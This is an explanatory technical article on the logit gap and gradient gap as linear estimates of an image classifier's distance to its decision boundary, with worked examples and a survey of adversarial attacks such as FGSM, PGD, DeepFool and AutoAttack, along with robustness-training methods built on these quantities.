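# The logit gap and the gradient gap as measures of a classifier's local robustness

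## Classifiers, small perturbations and the distance to the decision boundary

Researchers compute the logit gap and the gradient gap of a neural-network classifier at a single input to explain whether a small change to that input can alter the classifier's decision. The logit gap is the correct class's score minus the score of one competing class. The gradient gap measures how fast a small change to the input can reduce this difference. Researchers use both to study adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Most of this work concerns image classifiers.

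### Scores, probabilities and gradients

Suppose a small classifier sorts colour photographs into three classes: cat, dog and truck. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, so the input $x$ is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. (CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset of photographs in ten classes, has the same format.) The network turns these numbers into one raw score per class, called a logit and written $z_j$ for class $j$. The classifier's decision is the class with the largest logit. If a photograph of a cat yields logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck, the decision is cat, with a lead of 2 over dog.

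The softmax function converts logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For the cat photograph, softmax gives probabilities of 0.867 for cat, 0.117 for dog and 0.016 for truck. Adding the same constant to all three logits doesn't change these probabilities. Multiplying all three logits by ten raises the probability of cat to within a few billionths of 1, but the decision stays the same. Rescaling a classifier's logits by a positive factor can therefore change its confidence without changing its decisions.

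The usual measure of how wrong the network is on a training example is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. The loss here is 0.14, but it would be 2.14 if the correct label were dog. Training adjusts the network's weights step by step to reduce the average loss.

To do this, the training procedure differentiates the loss with respect to the weights. People who study robustness hold the weights fixed and differentiate with respect to the input. The input gradient of a logit, $\nabla_x z_j$, is a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each pixel value, and each slope is the rate at which $z_j$ rises as that value increases by a tiny amount. One backward pass through the network computes the whole list. The loss has an input gradient too, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*,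 write as a mixture of the logits' gradients. Because the probabilities sum to 1, their formula is equivalent to a weighted sum of differences, each competitor's gradient minus the correct class's:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \left(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

For the cat photograph the weights are 0.117 on dog's gradient minus cat's and 0.016 on truck's minus cat's.

### Small changes and budgets

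An adversarial example for a correctly classified image is another valid image, within a stated distance of the original, that the classifier puts in a wrong class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the norms commonly used to measure this distance, two of which matter most here. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. Carlini and Wagner caution that no such norm perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person.

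The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest distance the attacker may move an input. On CIFAR-10 the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets each of an image's 3,072 values change by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. A common $\ell_2$ budget on the same images is 0.5. The two budgets allow different perturbations. Changing every value by 8 levels gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget. Changing a single value by half its range stays within the $\ell_2$ budget but is about 16 times the $\ell_\infty$ budget.

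Changes of 3% can matter because their effects add up across many input values, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a score depends linearly on $n$ input values, with slopes of average size $m$, then moving every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score increases it by $\epsilon m n$. With 3,072 values, a budget of 8/255 and an average slope of only 0.02, dog's score rises by about 1.9, which is nearly enough to close cat's lead even if cat's score doesn't change. Random noise of the same size does far less because its effects mostly cancel. To know which way to move each value, an attacker needs the sign of its slope, which the input gradient gives.

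### Local robustness and the input margin

Local robustness is a property of a classifier at one input. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition in which a model is $\epsilon$-robust at $x$ if its decision stays the same at every point within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. This is a worst-case definition. An average-case definition would instead measure how often the decision changes across the neighbourhood, but an attacker needs only one point where it changes.

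The input margin is the size of the smallest change that alters the decision:

$$d_{in}(x) = \inf\{\|\delta\|_p : \hat{y}(x+\delta) \neq \hat{y}(x)\}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class and $p$ names the norm. It is the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, the surface on which two classes tie for the highest score. An image with an $\ell_\infty$ input margin of 10/255 is robust at a budget of 8/255 and not at 12/255, so this one number settles local robustness for every budget in that norm.

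Definitions of the margin vary a little. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, start from the correct class instead of the predicted one, which makes no difference when the classifier is right. They also require $x+\delta$ to be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. This can increase the margin but not reduce it, because it rules out some perturbations.

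The input margin is easy to define but much harder to compute. Most modern networks consist of linear steps separated by ReLUs, units that pass a positive number through unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Fixing which ReLUs are on and which are off makes the network linear and the problem easy, but $n$ ReLUs allow up to $2^n$ combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Their solver skips many of the combinations, and they used it to prove properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which allow up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, combinations. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) report in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness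 for ReLU Networks* that checking a single input on a network of that size can still take a few hours.

Even approximating the minimum is hard in general. Weng and colleagues also proved, for the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute changes), that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of $0.99 \ln n$ of the true minimum on every network with $n$ neurons. For 10,000 neurons that factor is about 9. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) builds on the proof of Katz and colleagues to show that the attacker's version of the problem, finding the change inside a box-shaped budget that raises the loss most, is NP-hard as well. These are worst-case results, and a particular network may be easier. But exact methods are still impractical for the large networks people care about, so researchers estimate the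 margin by attacking the model.

### The standard attacks

The simplest attack, which Goodfellow and colleagues named the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the full budget $\epsilon$ in that direction, giving $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. On a linear two-class model, this is the worst possible $\ell_\infty$ perturbation. On a deep network, it is an approximation based on the gradient at the starting point, but it often works well. With a large budget of 0.25 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it raised the error of one of their networks to 89.4%.

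Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps. After each step it recomputes the gradient, and if the image is outside the budget, it moves the image back to the nearest allowed point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist.

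Both attacks usually try to increase the cross-entropy loss. The Carlini-Wagner loss replaces it with a difference of logits, $\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$, which is negative when the correct class has the largest logit and positive when another class does. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives for their own attack, which targets a chosen wrong class and jointly minimises the perturbation size and the objective. The quality of the results differed by a factor of three between the best objective, a logit difference of this kind, and the worst, cross-entropy, which earlier papers had mostly recommended.

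FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack from Croce and Hein's 2019 paper, searches for the nearest adversarial example rather than any example within a perturbation budget. At each step it approximates the decision boundary with flat surfaces, picks the closest one by the ratio of the logit gap to the gradient gap, and moves towards it with a bias towards the original image. When it crosses the real boundary, it moves a tenth of the way back to the original and continues searching. It outputs a distance, so a single run gives a result for every budget.

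Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 as a combination of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximizes cross-entropy, and the other maximizes a ratio of two logit differences, which does not depend on the scale of the logits. The third attack is FAB. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and searches at random by querying the model's scores. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

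### What a failed attack leaves open

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly at every point within the budget. Researchers measure the share that are still classified correctly under a given attack. Any adversarial example the attack finds proves that the model is vulnerable, but the attack can miss others that exist, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. For the same reason, the distance an attack finds for a single image is an upper bound on its input margin.

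Attacks give an upper bound on a classifier's robustness, and this bound has often been far above the true value. Defensive distillation, an early defence that trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built attacks that succeeded on every image. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.5% accuracy under PGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0% under PGD with the logit-based loss.

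Failures like that usually come from gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples that do exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. They also listed warning signs, such as a one-step attack that outperforms a many-step one, or random sampling that finds adversarial examples when gradient-based attacks fail. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that these signs miss some cases and cannot serve as a conclusive test, although other researchers had begun to use them as one.

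Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs perturbed by an attack to raise the model's loss, has held up far better. Mądry and colleagues use PGD as the attack and describe the training as choosing the weights that minimise the highest loss within the budget. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of their CIFAR-10 model only from 47.0% to 44.0%.

Researchers usually don't know how far any such figure lies above the true robust accuracy. In one favourable case on MNIST, a proof guarantees that a model's robust accuracy is at least 93.32% and AutoAttack shows that it is at most 93.96%, which leaves 64 of the 10,000 test images undecided. Without a proof, the upper bound stays where it is until someone finds a better attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, therefore lists the best known accuracy for each model beside the AutoAttack figure, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation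 via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes.

Estimates of the input margin need the same caution. Ngnawé and colleagues used FAB to estimate the margin for each of 10,000 test images, then computed the share that were correctly classified and had an estimated margin above 8/255. That share differed from AutoAttack's robust accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on average across their CIFAR-10 models. The agreement is reassuring, but FAB is one of AutoAttack's four attacks, so both numbers would be too high if all four missed an adversarial example.

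Attacks are also slow. On a CIFAR-10 image that survives, AutoAttack's standard settings use 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 further queries, and the result shows only that none of the attacks succeeded. A single forward pass gives all ten logits, and ten backward passes give their input gradients. What can we learn about the input margin from quantities like these, computed at the input alone?

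## The ratio of logit gap to gradient gap

If a network is almost linear near an image, its logits and their gradients at that image are enough to estimate the input margin. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) derive this estimate in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* and call its two parts the logit gap and the gradient gap.

### Closing the gap to one competitor

Take an image $x$ of class $y$, pick one competing class $j$, and add a small change $\delta$ to the image. To a linear approximation, each logit changes by the inner product of $\delta$ with that logit's gradient:

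$$z_y(x+\delta) \approx z_y + \delta^\top \nabla_x z_y, \qquad z_j(x+\delta) \approx z_j + \delta^\top \nabla_x z_j$$

The competitor overtakes the correct class when its new logit is the larger one. Moving the logits to one side and the gradients to the other gives the condition

$$z_y - z_j < -\delta^\top\left(\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\right)$$

The left side is the logit gap, and the right side is the amount by which the change $\delta$ reduces it. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ wants the right side to be as large as possible. Each pixel value contributes its own change multiplied by its own slope, so the attacker should move every value by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction shrinks the lead:

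$$\delta = -\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\right)$$

This is an FGSM step on a difference of two logits instead of the training loss. Every pixel value now works against the correct class, and the total reduction is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute slopes, which is the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient difference. The competitor therefore overtakes when

$$\epsilon > \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\|_1}$$

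The ratio is the logit gap divided by the gradient gap. In the earlier example, the cat logit exceeded the dog logit by 2 on an image of 3,072 values. If the slopes of that difference average 0.02 in absolute value, the gradient gap is about 61 and the ratio is 0.033, or 8.3/255. The linear model thus predicts that an attack towards dog at the usual budget of 8/255 will narrowly fail.

### Other norms

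The same argument works for other ways of measuring the change, but the gradient gap then needs a different norm. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, use Hölder's inequality, which limits how large an inner product can be:

$$|\delta^\top v| \leq \|\delta\|_p \, \|v\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

The $\ell_q$ norm is the dual of the $\ell_p$ norm. Let $v$ be the gradient difference. To produce a tie in the linear model, $\delta^\top v$ must equal the logit gap in size, so $\|\delta\|_p$ must be at least the logit gap divided by $\|v\|_q$. For any $v$, some $\delta$ attains this minimum. When $p = \infty$, the sign perturbation attains it, so it is the best possible $\ell_\infty$ attack on the linear model.

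For an $\ell_2$ attack, the gradient gap is the $\ell_2$ norm of the gradient difference, because the $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual. The most efficient $\ell_2$ change points along that difference. If the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute changes) limits the attacker, the most efficient change alters only the pixel value with the steepest slope, so the gradient gap is the largest absolute slope, the $\ell_\infty$ norm. A gradient gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which norm limits the attacker.

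### The nearest competitor

A decision changes as soon as any competitor overtakes, so the estimate for the image is the smallest ratio over all competitors:

$$\tilde{d}(x) = \min_{j \neq y} \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\|_q}$$

This is the linear distance estimate. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, prove that the perturbation with the smallest ratio is the smallest one that makes the linearised classifier wrong. The competitor that wins the minimum need not be the runner-up. Consider an invented classifier with two input values, in arbitrary units, and three classes:

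| Class | Logit | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|
| $y$ (correct) | 5 | (1, 0) |
| $a$ | 4 | (0.8, 0.1) |
| $b$ | 2 | (−2, 3) |

Class $a$'s logit is only 1 below $y$'s, but their gradients are almost the same. The gradient difference is (0.2, −0.1), which has an $\ell_1$ norm of 0.3, so the $\ell_\infty$ distance to $a$ is 1/0.3, or 3.33. Class $b$'s logit is 3 below $y$'s, but its gradient difference is (3, −3), which has an $\ell_1$ norm of 6, so the distance to $b$ is only 3/6, or 0.5.

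Both sign perturbations happen to point the same way, towards a lower first value and a higher second one, so we can watch all three logits along a single path. After a step of 0.5, $y$ has fallen to 4.5 and $b$ has risen to 4.5, while $a$ is at 3.65. By the time $a$ finally catches $y$, after a step of 3.33, both are at 1.67 and $b$ is at 18.67. The other norms give different distances but the same nearest class:

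| Norm limiting the attacker | Norm of the gradient gap | Distance to $a$ | Distance to $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | 3.33 | 0.50 |
| $\ell_2$ | $\ell_2$ | 4.47 | 0.71 |
| $\ell_1$ | $\ell_\infty$ | 5.00 | 1.00 |

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) describes the logit gap as a distance to cover and the gradient gap as the speed at which an attacker covers it. AutoAttack targets the nine competitors with the highest logits, even on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset with 1,000 classes. Melamed and colleagues instead compute the ratio for the top 100 classes and target the nine with the smallest ratios. They show two ImageNet images on which AutoAttack failed but their attack succeeded, by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits. In their tests on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, their attack succeeded on every image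 that AutoAttack did, plus several more, with about a fifth of the computation. This is good evidence that the ratio ranks competitors better than the logits do. The distance estimates could still be wrong, because multiplying them all by the same factor wouldn't change the ranking.

They stop at 100 classes because each class needs its own backward pass. This takes little computation for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but a lot for ImageNet. Huang and colleagues wanted adversarial examples at every training step, so they used the gradient of the loss instead, which takes only one pass.

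### When the estimate is exact

If a classifier's logits are linear functions of the input plus constants, and any input counts as valid, the linear distance estimate equals the input margin. Requiring the input to be a valid image can increase the margin but cannot reduce it.

ReLU networks are only piecewise linear. In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) give a sufficient condition for the smallest ratio to equal the input margin in these networks. Let $l(x)$ be the radius of the largest $\ell_2$ ball around $x$ within which every logit is affine (a linear function plus a constant). The two quantities are equal if $l(x)$ is at least as large as the input margin (Lemma 1), because the nearest change of decision then happens inside the ball, where the linear approximation has no error and the derivation above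 holds exactly. When the condition may not hold, they call the same formula the linearized robustness of the classifier at $x$. Their version starts from the predicted class instead of the correct one, so it doesn't need a label.

The lemma is hard to apply because its condition involves the input margin, which is the unknown. Croce and colleagues, whose result covers every $\ell_p$ norm, replace the condition with one we can check. A ReLU network stays linear until some ReLU switches on or off. Within the current linear piece, the input to each ReLU is an affine function of the image, so the distance to its switching point is again a ratio, the absolute value of that input divided by the dual norm of its gradient. The smallest of these distances is the distance to the edge of the piece. If the linear distance estimate is no larger than this, it is exactly the input margin. Otherwise, we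 know only that the decision can't change before the edge.

Outside its exact range, the linear distance estimate is neither an upper bound nor a lower bound on the input margin, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 and the lead shrinks at a rate of 1 per unit of movement, so the estimate is 2. After 0.5 units, with the lead at 1.5, a ReLU switches on. If the lead then shrinks at a rate of 3, it reaches zero at a distance of 1. If it shrinks at a rate of 0.5, it reaches zero at 3.5. The estimate is the same in both cases because the logits and gradients at the starting point are identical.

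Most networks are outside that range. Etmann and colleagues say that real networks typically violate their condition, and Croce and colleagues found that the linear pieces of normally trained networks are too small to give meaningful guarantees. For such networks, the estimate relies on the gradients staying roughly the same from one piece to the next, which can only be tested by experiment.

### What rescaling does to the ratio

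Two changes to the logits leave every decision alone, and the ratio passes the test of ignoring both. One is to multiply all the logits by the same positive constant $c$:

$$\frac{c z_y - c z_j}{\|c\nabla_x z_y - c\nabla_x z_j\|_q} = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\|_q}$$

If we multiply the logits of the three-class example by ten, the logit gaps become 10 and 30 and the $\ell_1$ gradient gaps become 3 and 60, but the distances are still 3.33 and 0.5. Multiplying the weights and biases of a network's last layer by ten therefore makes its logit gaps ten times larger without changing how easy the network is to attack. Dividing them by ten makes the gradient gaps ten times smaller, which looks better but also leaves the network's robustness unchanged.

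The other change is to add the same function $h(x)$ to every logit. The function cancels in $z_y - z_j$, and its gradient cancels in $\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j$, so the numerator and denominator both stay the same, although the individual gradients change. For example, adding seven times the first input value to all three logits turns the gradients into (8, 0), (7.8, 0.1) and (5, 3). The gradient of $y$ is now eight times as long, but the classifier makes the same decision at every input. Etmann and colleagues make the general point that the differences between scores carry information about a decision, though the scores themselves may not.

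These invariances depend on using logits. Huang and colleagues apply the same formula to the softmax probabilities, which tie at the same inputs as the logits but curve differently between those inputs. In the three-class example, the estimated distances from the probabilities are 1.66 for $b$ and 2.16 for $a$, so the nearest class is right but its distance is more than three times too large. Multiplying the logits by ten pushes the probability of $y$ close to 1 and raises the smallest ratio to about 3,700. That ratio is for $a$, so the nearest class is now wrong too. Near-certain probabilities are almost flat, and dividing by their small slopes can give a very large distance even when the boundary is close.

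### Raising the ratio

Shafahi and colleagues derive three strategies from the formula for making a classifier more robust. Training can increase the logit gap, shrink the gradients of the logits, or align the competing classes' gradients with the correct class's gradient, which they call gradient coherence. When two gradients align, an attacker can't lower the correct class's logit without also lowering the competing class's logit.

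For the $\ell_2$ norm, the law of cosines separates size from alignment:

$$\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\|_2^2 = \|\nabla_x z_y\|_2^2 + \|\nabla_x z_j\|_2^2 - 2\,\|\nabla_x z_y\|_2\,\|\nabla_x z_j\|_2 \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. In the three-class example, the gradients of $y$ and $a$ have lengths 1 and 0.81 and a cosine of 0.99, which gives a gradient gap of 0.22 and a distance of 4.47. If $a$'s gradient had the same length but stood at a right angle to $y$'s, the gradient gap would be 1.28 and the distance only 0.78. Alignment accounts for most of the apparent safety from $a$. Class $b$ has a gradient 3.61 long that points partly away from $y$'s, with a cosine of −0.55, and it is the dangerous one.

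These strategies aren't independent. A larger logit gap helps only if the gradient gap doesn't grow in proportion, so simply scaling up the logits during training doesn't help. Changes in the gradients' size and alignment can also offset each other with no effect on the classifier. For example, the shift by seven times the first input value raises the cosine between $y$ and $b$ from −0.55 to 0.86, but it also lengthens both gradients, and the gradient gap stays at 4.24. Looking only at alignment would wrongly suggest that the classifier had improved, while looking only at gradient size would suggest that it had got worse.

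### Attacks and training methods built on the formula

Researchers reached this formula several times, for different purposes. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, used it as an attack, and published the work at a conference in 2016. They describe the inputs that a linear classifier assigns to one class as a polyhedron, a region with flat faces, one for each competitor that borders it. The nearest adversarial example is the projection of the image onto the nearest face. A deep network's regions have curved faces, so DeepFool repeats the linear calculation:

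1. Compute the logit gap and the gradient gap for every competitor at the current image.
2. Pick the competitor with the smallest ratio and move the image to the point where the linear model predicts a tie.
3. If the decision hasn't changed, recompute everything at the new image and go back to step 1.

DeepFool finally lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure that it crosses the boundary. The length of its first step is the linear distance estimate, and later steps correct for curvature only if the first falls short of the boundary. In the one-dimensional example where the lead shrinks more slowly after the ReLU switches, DeepFool moves 2 units, finds a remaining lead of 0.75, and moves another 1.5 to reach the boundary at 3.5. Where the lead shrinks faster, the first step of 2 units passes the boundary at 1. Because the decision has changed, DeepFool stops and reports twice the true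 distance, whereas FAB would step back and keep searching. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their method is greedy and doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation. But like any successful attack, a completed run gives an upper bound on the input margin, which the ratio alone can't provide.

On one CIFAR-10 network, the $\ell_2$ length of DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's. An earlier optimisation method averaged 2.4%, but took more than 50 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 seconds for DeepFool. FGSM averaged 12%, although that comparison favours DeepFool because FGSM is an $\ell_\infty$ attack and the experiment used one step size for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images.

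Huang and colleagues released their version in the same month as DeepFool, November 2015. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, arrived at it again, credit Huang and colleagues with an independent derivation, and turned the formula into a training loss. They choose a target distance $\gamma$ and penalise each training image for each competitor that the linear model places closer than that:

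$$\max\left\{0,\ \gamma - \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\|_q}\right\}$$

An image on the right side of the boundary but closer to it than $\gamma$ has a penalty equal to the shortfall. A misclassified image has a negative ratio, so its penalty is $\gamma$ plus the distance back to the boundary. The loss for the image is either the sum or the maximum of these penalties over the other classes. Elsayed and colleagues also apply the formula to hidden layers, with the layer's output in place of the image.

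Differentiating this loss with respect to the weights would require second derivatives, because the gradient gap is already a derivative. To avoid this extra computation, they treat the gradient gap as a constant within each training step and recompute it at the next one. Each step is therefore meant to widen the logit gap relative to the current gradient gap, but not to shrink the gradient gap directly. On ImageNet they penalised only the competitor with the highest logit and report that adding more classes didn't help. This shortcut is risky because, in the three-class example, the penalty would apply to $a$ and ignore $b$. The trained ImageNet model had 44% accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.1, compared with 33% for an ordinary model. FGSM is a weak attack, and these experiments predate AutoAttack, so the result is little evidence of how the model would perform against a stronger one.

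Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, also present the $\ell_2$ formula. Etmann and colleagues list theirs as an independent derivation, but Jakubovitz and Giryes themselves credit the result to DeepFool. Their own addition is a simpler lower bound on the estimate:

$$\tilde{d}(x) \geq \frac{\min_{j \neq y} |z_y - z_j|}{\sqrt{2}\,\|J(x)\|_F}$$

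Here $J(x)$ is the Jacobian, the table of all the logits' input gradients, and $\|J(x)\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The bound follows from the law of cosines above if we assume the worst alignment and include every class's gradient. The bound is convenient for training because a penalty on $\|J(x)\|_F$ requires only one gradient per class, while a penalty on every pair of gradient differences among $K$ classes has $K(K-1)/2$ terms.

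The bound is loose because it ignores alignment and combines the smallest logit gap with the gradients of all the classes. In the three-class example it is 0.18, about a quarter of the $\ell_2$ estimate of 0.71. It also loses one of the invariances, since adding seven times the first input value to every logit lowers it to 0.06 without changing the classifier. Because it is a lower bound on the linear estimate, it isn't guaranteed to bound the input margin unless that estimate is exact.

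In Jakubovitz and Giryes's tests on CIFAR-10, using it as a training penalty raised the average perturbation that DeepFool needed from 1.2% of the image's length to 3.4%. An earlier penalty on the gradient differences themselves, which is closer to the real denominator, raised the average only to 2.1%. The tests used DeepFool, FGSM and an attack that alters one pixel at a time, but not PGD, so the ranking of the two penalties might not hold under stronger attacks.

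## What the logit gap alone can and cannot show

The logit gap takes less compute than the other half of the ratio, the gradient gap, because it needs no backward passes. A system that classifies a stream of images could therefore monitor the logit margin, which is the top class's logit minus the runner-up's, with almost no extra computation. This would help only if the images with small logit margins were also close to the decision boundary.

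### Margins in the logits, the features and the input

Most classifiers end in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn an image $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, its features, and the last layer computes each logit as $z_j = w_j^\top h(x) + b_j$, with one weight vector $w_j$ and one constant $b_j$ per class. Ngnawé and colleagues measure the logit margin from the predicted class $i$, so they don't need a label:

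$$d_{out}(x) = z_i - \max_{j \neq i} z_j$$

The feature margin is the distance from $h(x)$ to the nearest point in feature space where another class ties with class $i$:

$$d_{feat}(x) = \min_{j \neq i} \frac{z_i - z_j}{\|w_i - w_j\|_q}$$

The feature margin is the linear distance estimate with the features in place of the image. It is exact because the last layer is linear. If all pairs of weight vectors are the same distance apart, the feature margin is the logit margin divided by a constant.

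The input margin $d_{in}(x)$ is a distance between images. Neither quantity measures it, because the layers that compute the features can stretch distances around one image and compress them around another.

Two ways of rescaling a network distinguish the three margins without changing any of the network's decisions. The first multiplies the last layer's weights and biases by ten. The second multiplies every feature by ten and divides the last layer's weights by ten, which leaves the logits unchanged.

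| Margin | Last layer multiplied by 10 | Features multiplied by 10, last-layer weights divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 10 times larger | unchanged |
| Feature margin | unchanged | 10 times larger |
| Input margin | unchanged | unchanged |

Raw logit margins can't be compared between models. Dividing by the weight difference doesn't solve the problem, because the scale of the features is also arbitrary.

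### Scale differences in practice

Real models differ in this way even without deliberate rescaling. For each model they tested, Ngnawé and colleagues found the logit margin below which 95% of the non-robust images fall, at the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10 this threshold ranged from 1.20 to 11.04, so an image with a logit margin of 5 would look robust on the model with the lowest threshold but not on the one with the highest. The model with the lowest threshold is also the more robust of the two, with 51.1% robust accuracy against 36.9%. Overall scale may not explain the whole difference, since the models' gradient gaps may also differ for other reasons, but either way we can't interpret a logit margin of 5 without knowing which model produced it.

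The scale of the logits also affects attacks. When a model's logits are so large that the correct class has a probability of almost exactly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and PGD has no direction to move in. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 model whose loss gradient was zero at almost every pixel value. PGD was ineffective against the original model, but dividing the logits by a constant before running the attack gave a much lower and more accurate estimate of its robustness. The Carlini-Wagner loss, a plain difference of logits, doesn't saturate like this, but it still scales with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradients too, as Croce and Hein point out.

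Their remedy is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which one of AutoAttack's two versions of PGD maximises:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{j \neq y} z_j - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ is the largest logit and $z_{(3)}$ the third largest. For the cat photograph with logits of 4, 2 and 0, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying the logits by ten gives −20/40, the same value, and a constant added to all three cancels in both differences. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the classifier is right and positive when it is wrong. When the attacker wants a particular wrong class, Croce and Hein put that class's logit in the numerator and replace the third-largest logit in the denominator with the average of the third and fourth. Without the change to the denominator, the loss would stay at −1 whenever the target was the third-ranked class, so the attack would have no gradient to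 follow.

Croce and Hein tested the losses on 43 models trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness. With their improved PGD, average robust accuracy was 54.0% under cross-entropy, 49.5% under the plain logit difference and 48.5% under DLR, where lower means a stronger attack. DLR's average gain over the plain difference is small, and its main benefit is on models where the plain difference does badly. On individual models, the plain difference did up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better.

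DLR is scale-free, but it isn't a distance. It contains no gradients, so two models with the same logits at an image get the same value even if changing one model's prediction takes ten times the perturbation. It can also rank two images in the opposite order from the logit margin. Logits of 4, 3 and 2.9 give a DLR of −0.91, which looks safer than the cat's −0.5, although the logit margin is 1 and the cat's is 2. Croce and Hein designed DLR to guide an attack, and their experiments don't support using it to score how brittle an image is.

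### Ranking images within one model

Scale doesn't affect the ranking of images within a single model, because multiplying every logit by ten multiplies every image's logit gap by ten and leaves their order unchanged. But that order may still be wrong as a ranking of distance to the decision boundary, because the logit gap leaves out the gradient gap, which varies from image to image. Suppose one image has a logit gap of 2 and a gradient gap of 61, while another has a logit gap of 3 and a gradient gap of 120. The linear distance estimates are 8.4/255 and 6.4/255, so the image with the larger logit gap is estimated to be closer to the boundary.

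A model's decisions place no limit on how badly its logit margins can rank images by input margin. We could multiply all the logits at each image by a positive number that depends on the image. Every decision and input margin would stay the same, but we could choose the multipliers to put the logit margins in any order. Whether logit margins rank images correctly therefore depends on how training shapes real networks, which only experiments can show.

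Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if the two orders agree for every pair of inputs:

$$d_{in}(x_1) \leq d_{in}(x_2) \iff d_{out}(x_1) \leq d_{out}(x_2)$$

They prove that a model is margin-consistent if and only if its logit margin can perfectly detect non-robust images. This means that for every budget $\epsilon$ and every finite set of images, some logit-margin threshold $\lambda$ separates the non-robust images (those with $d_{in} \leq \epsilon$) from the robust ones.

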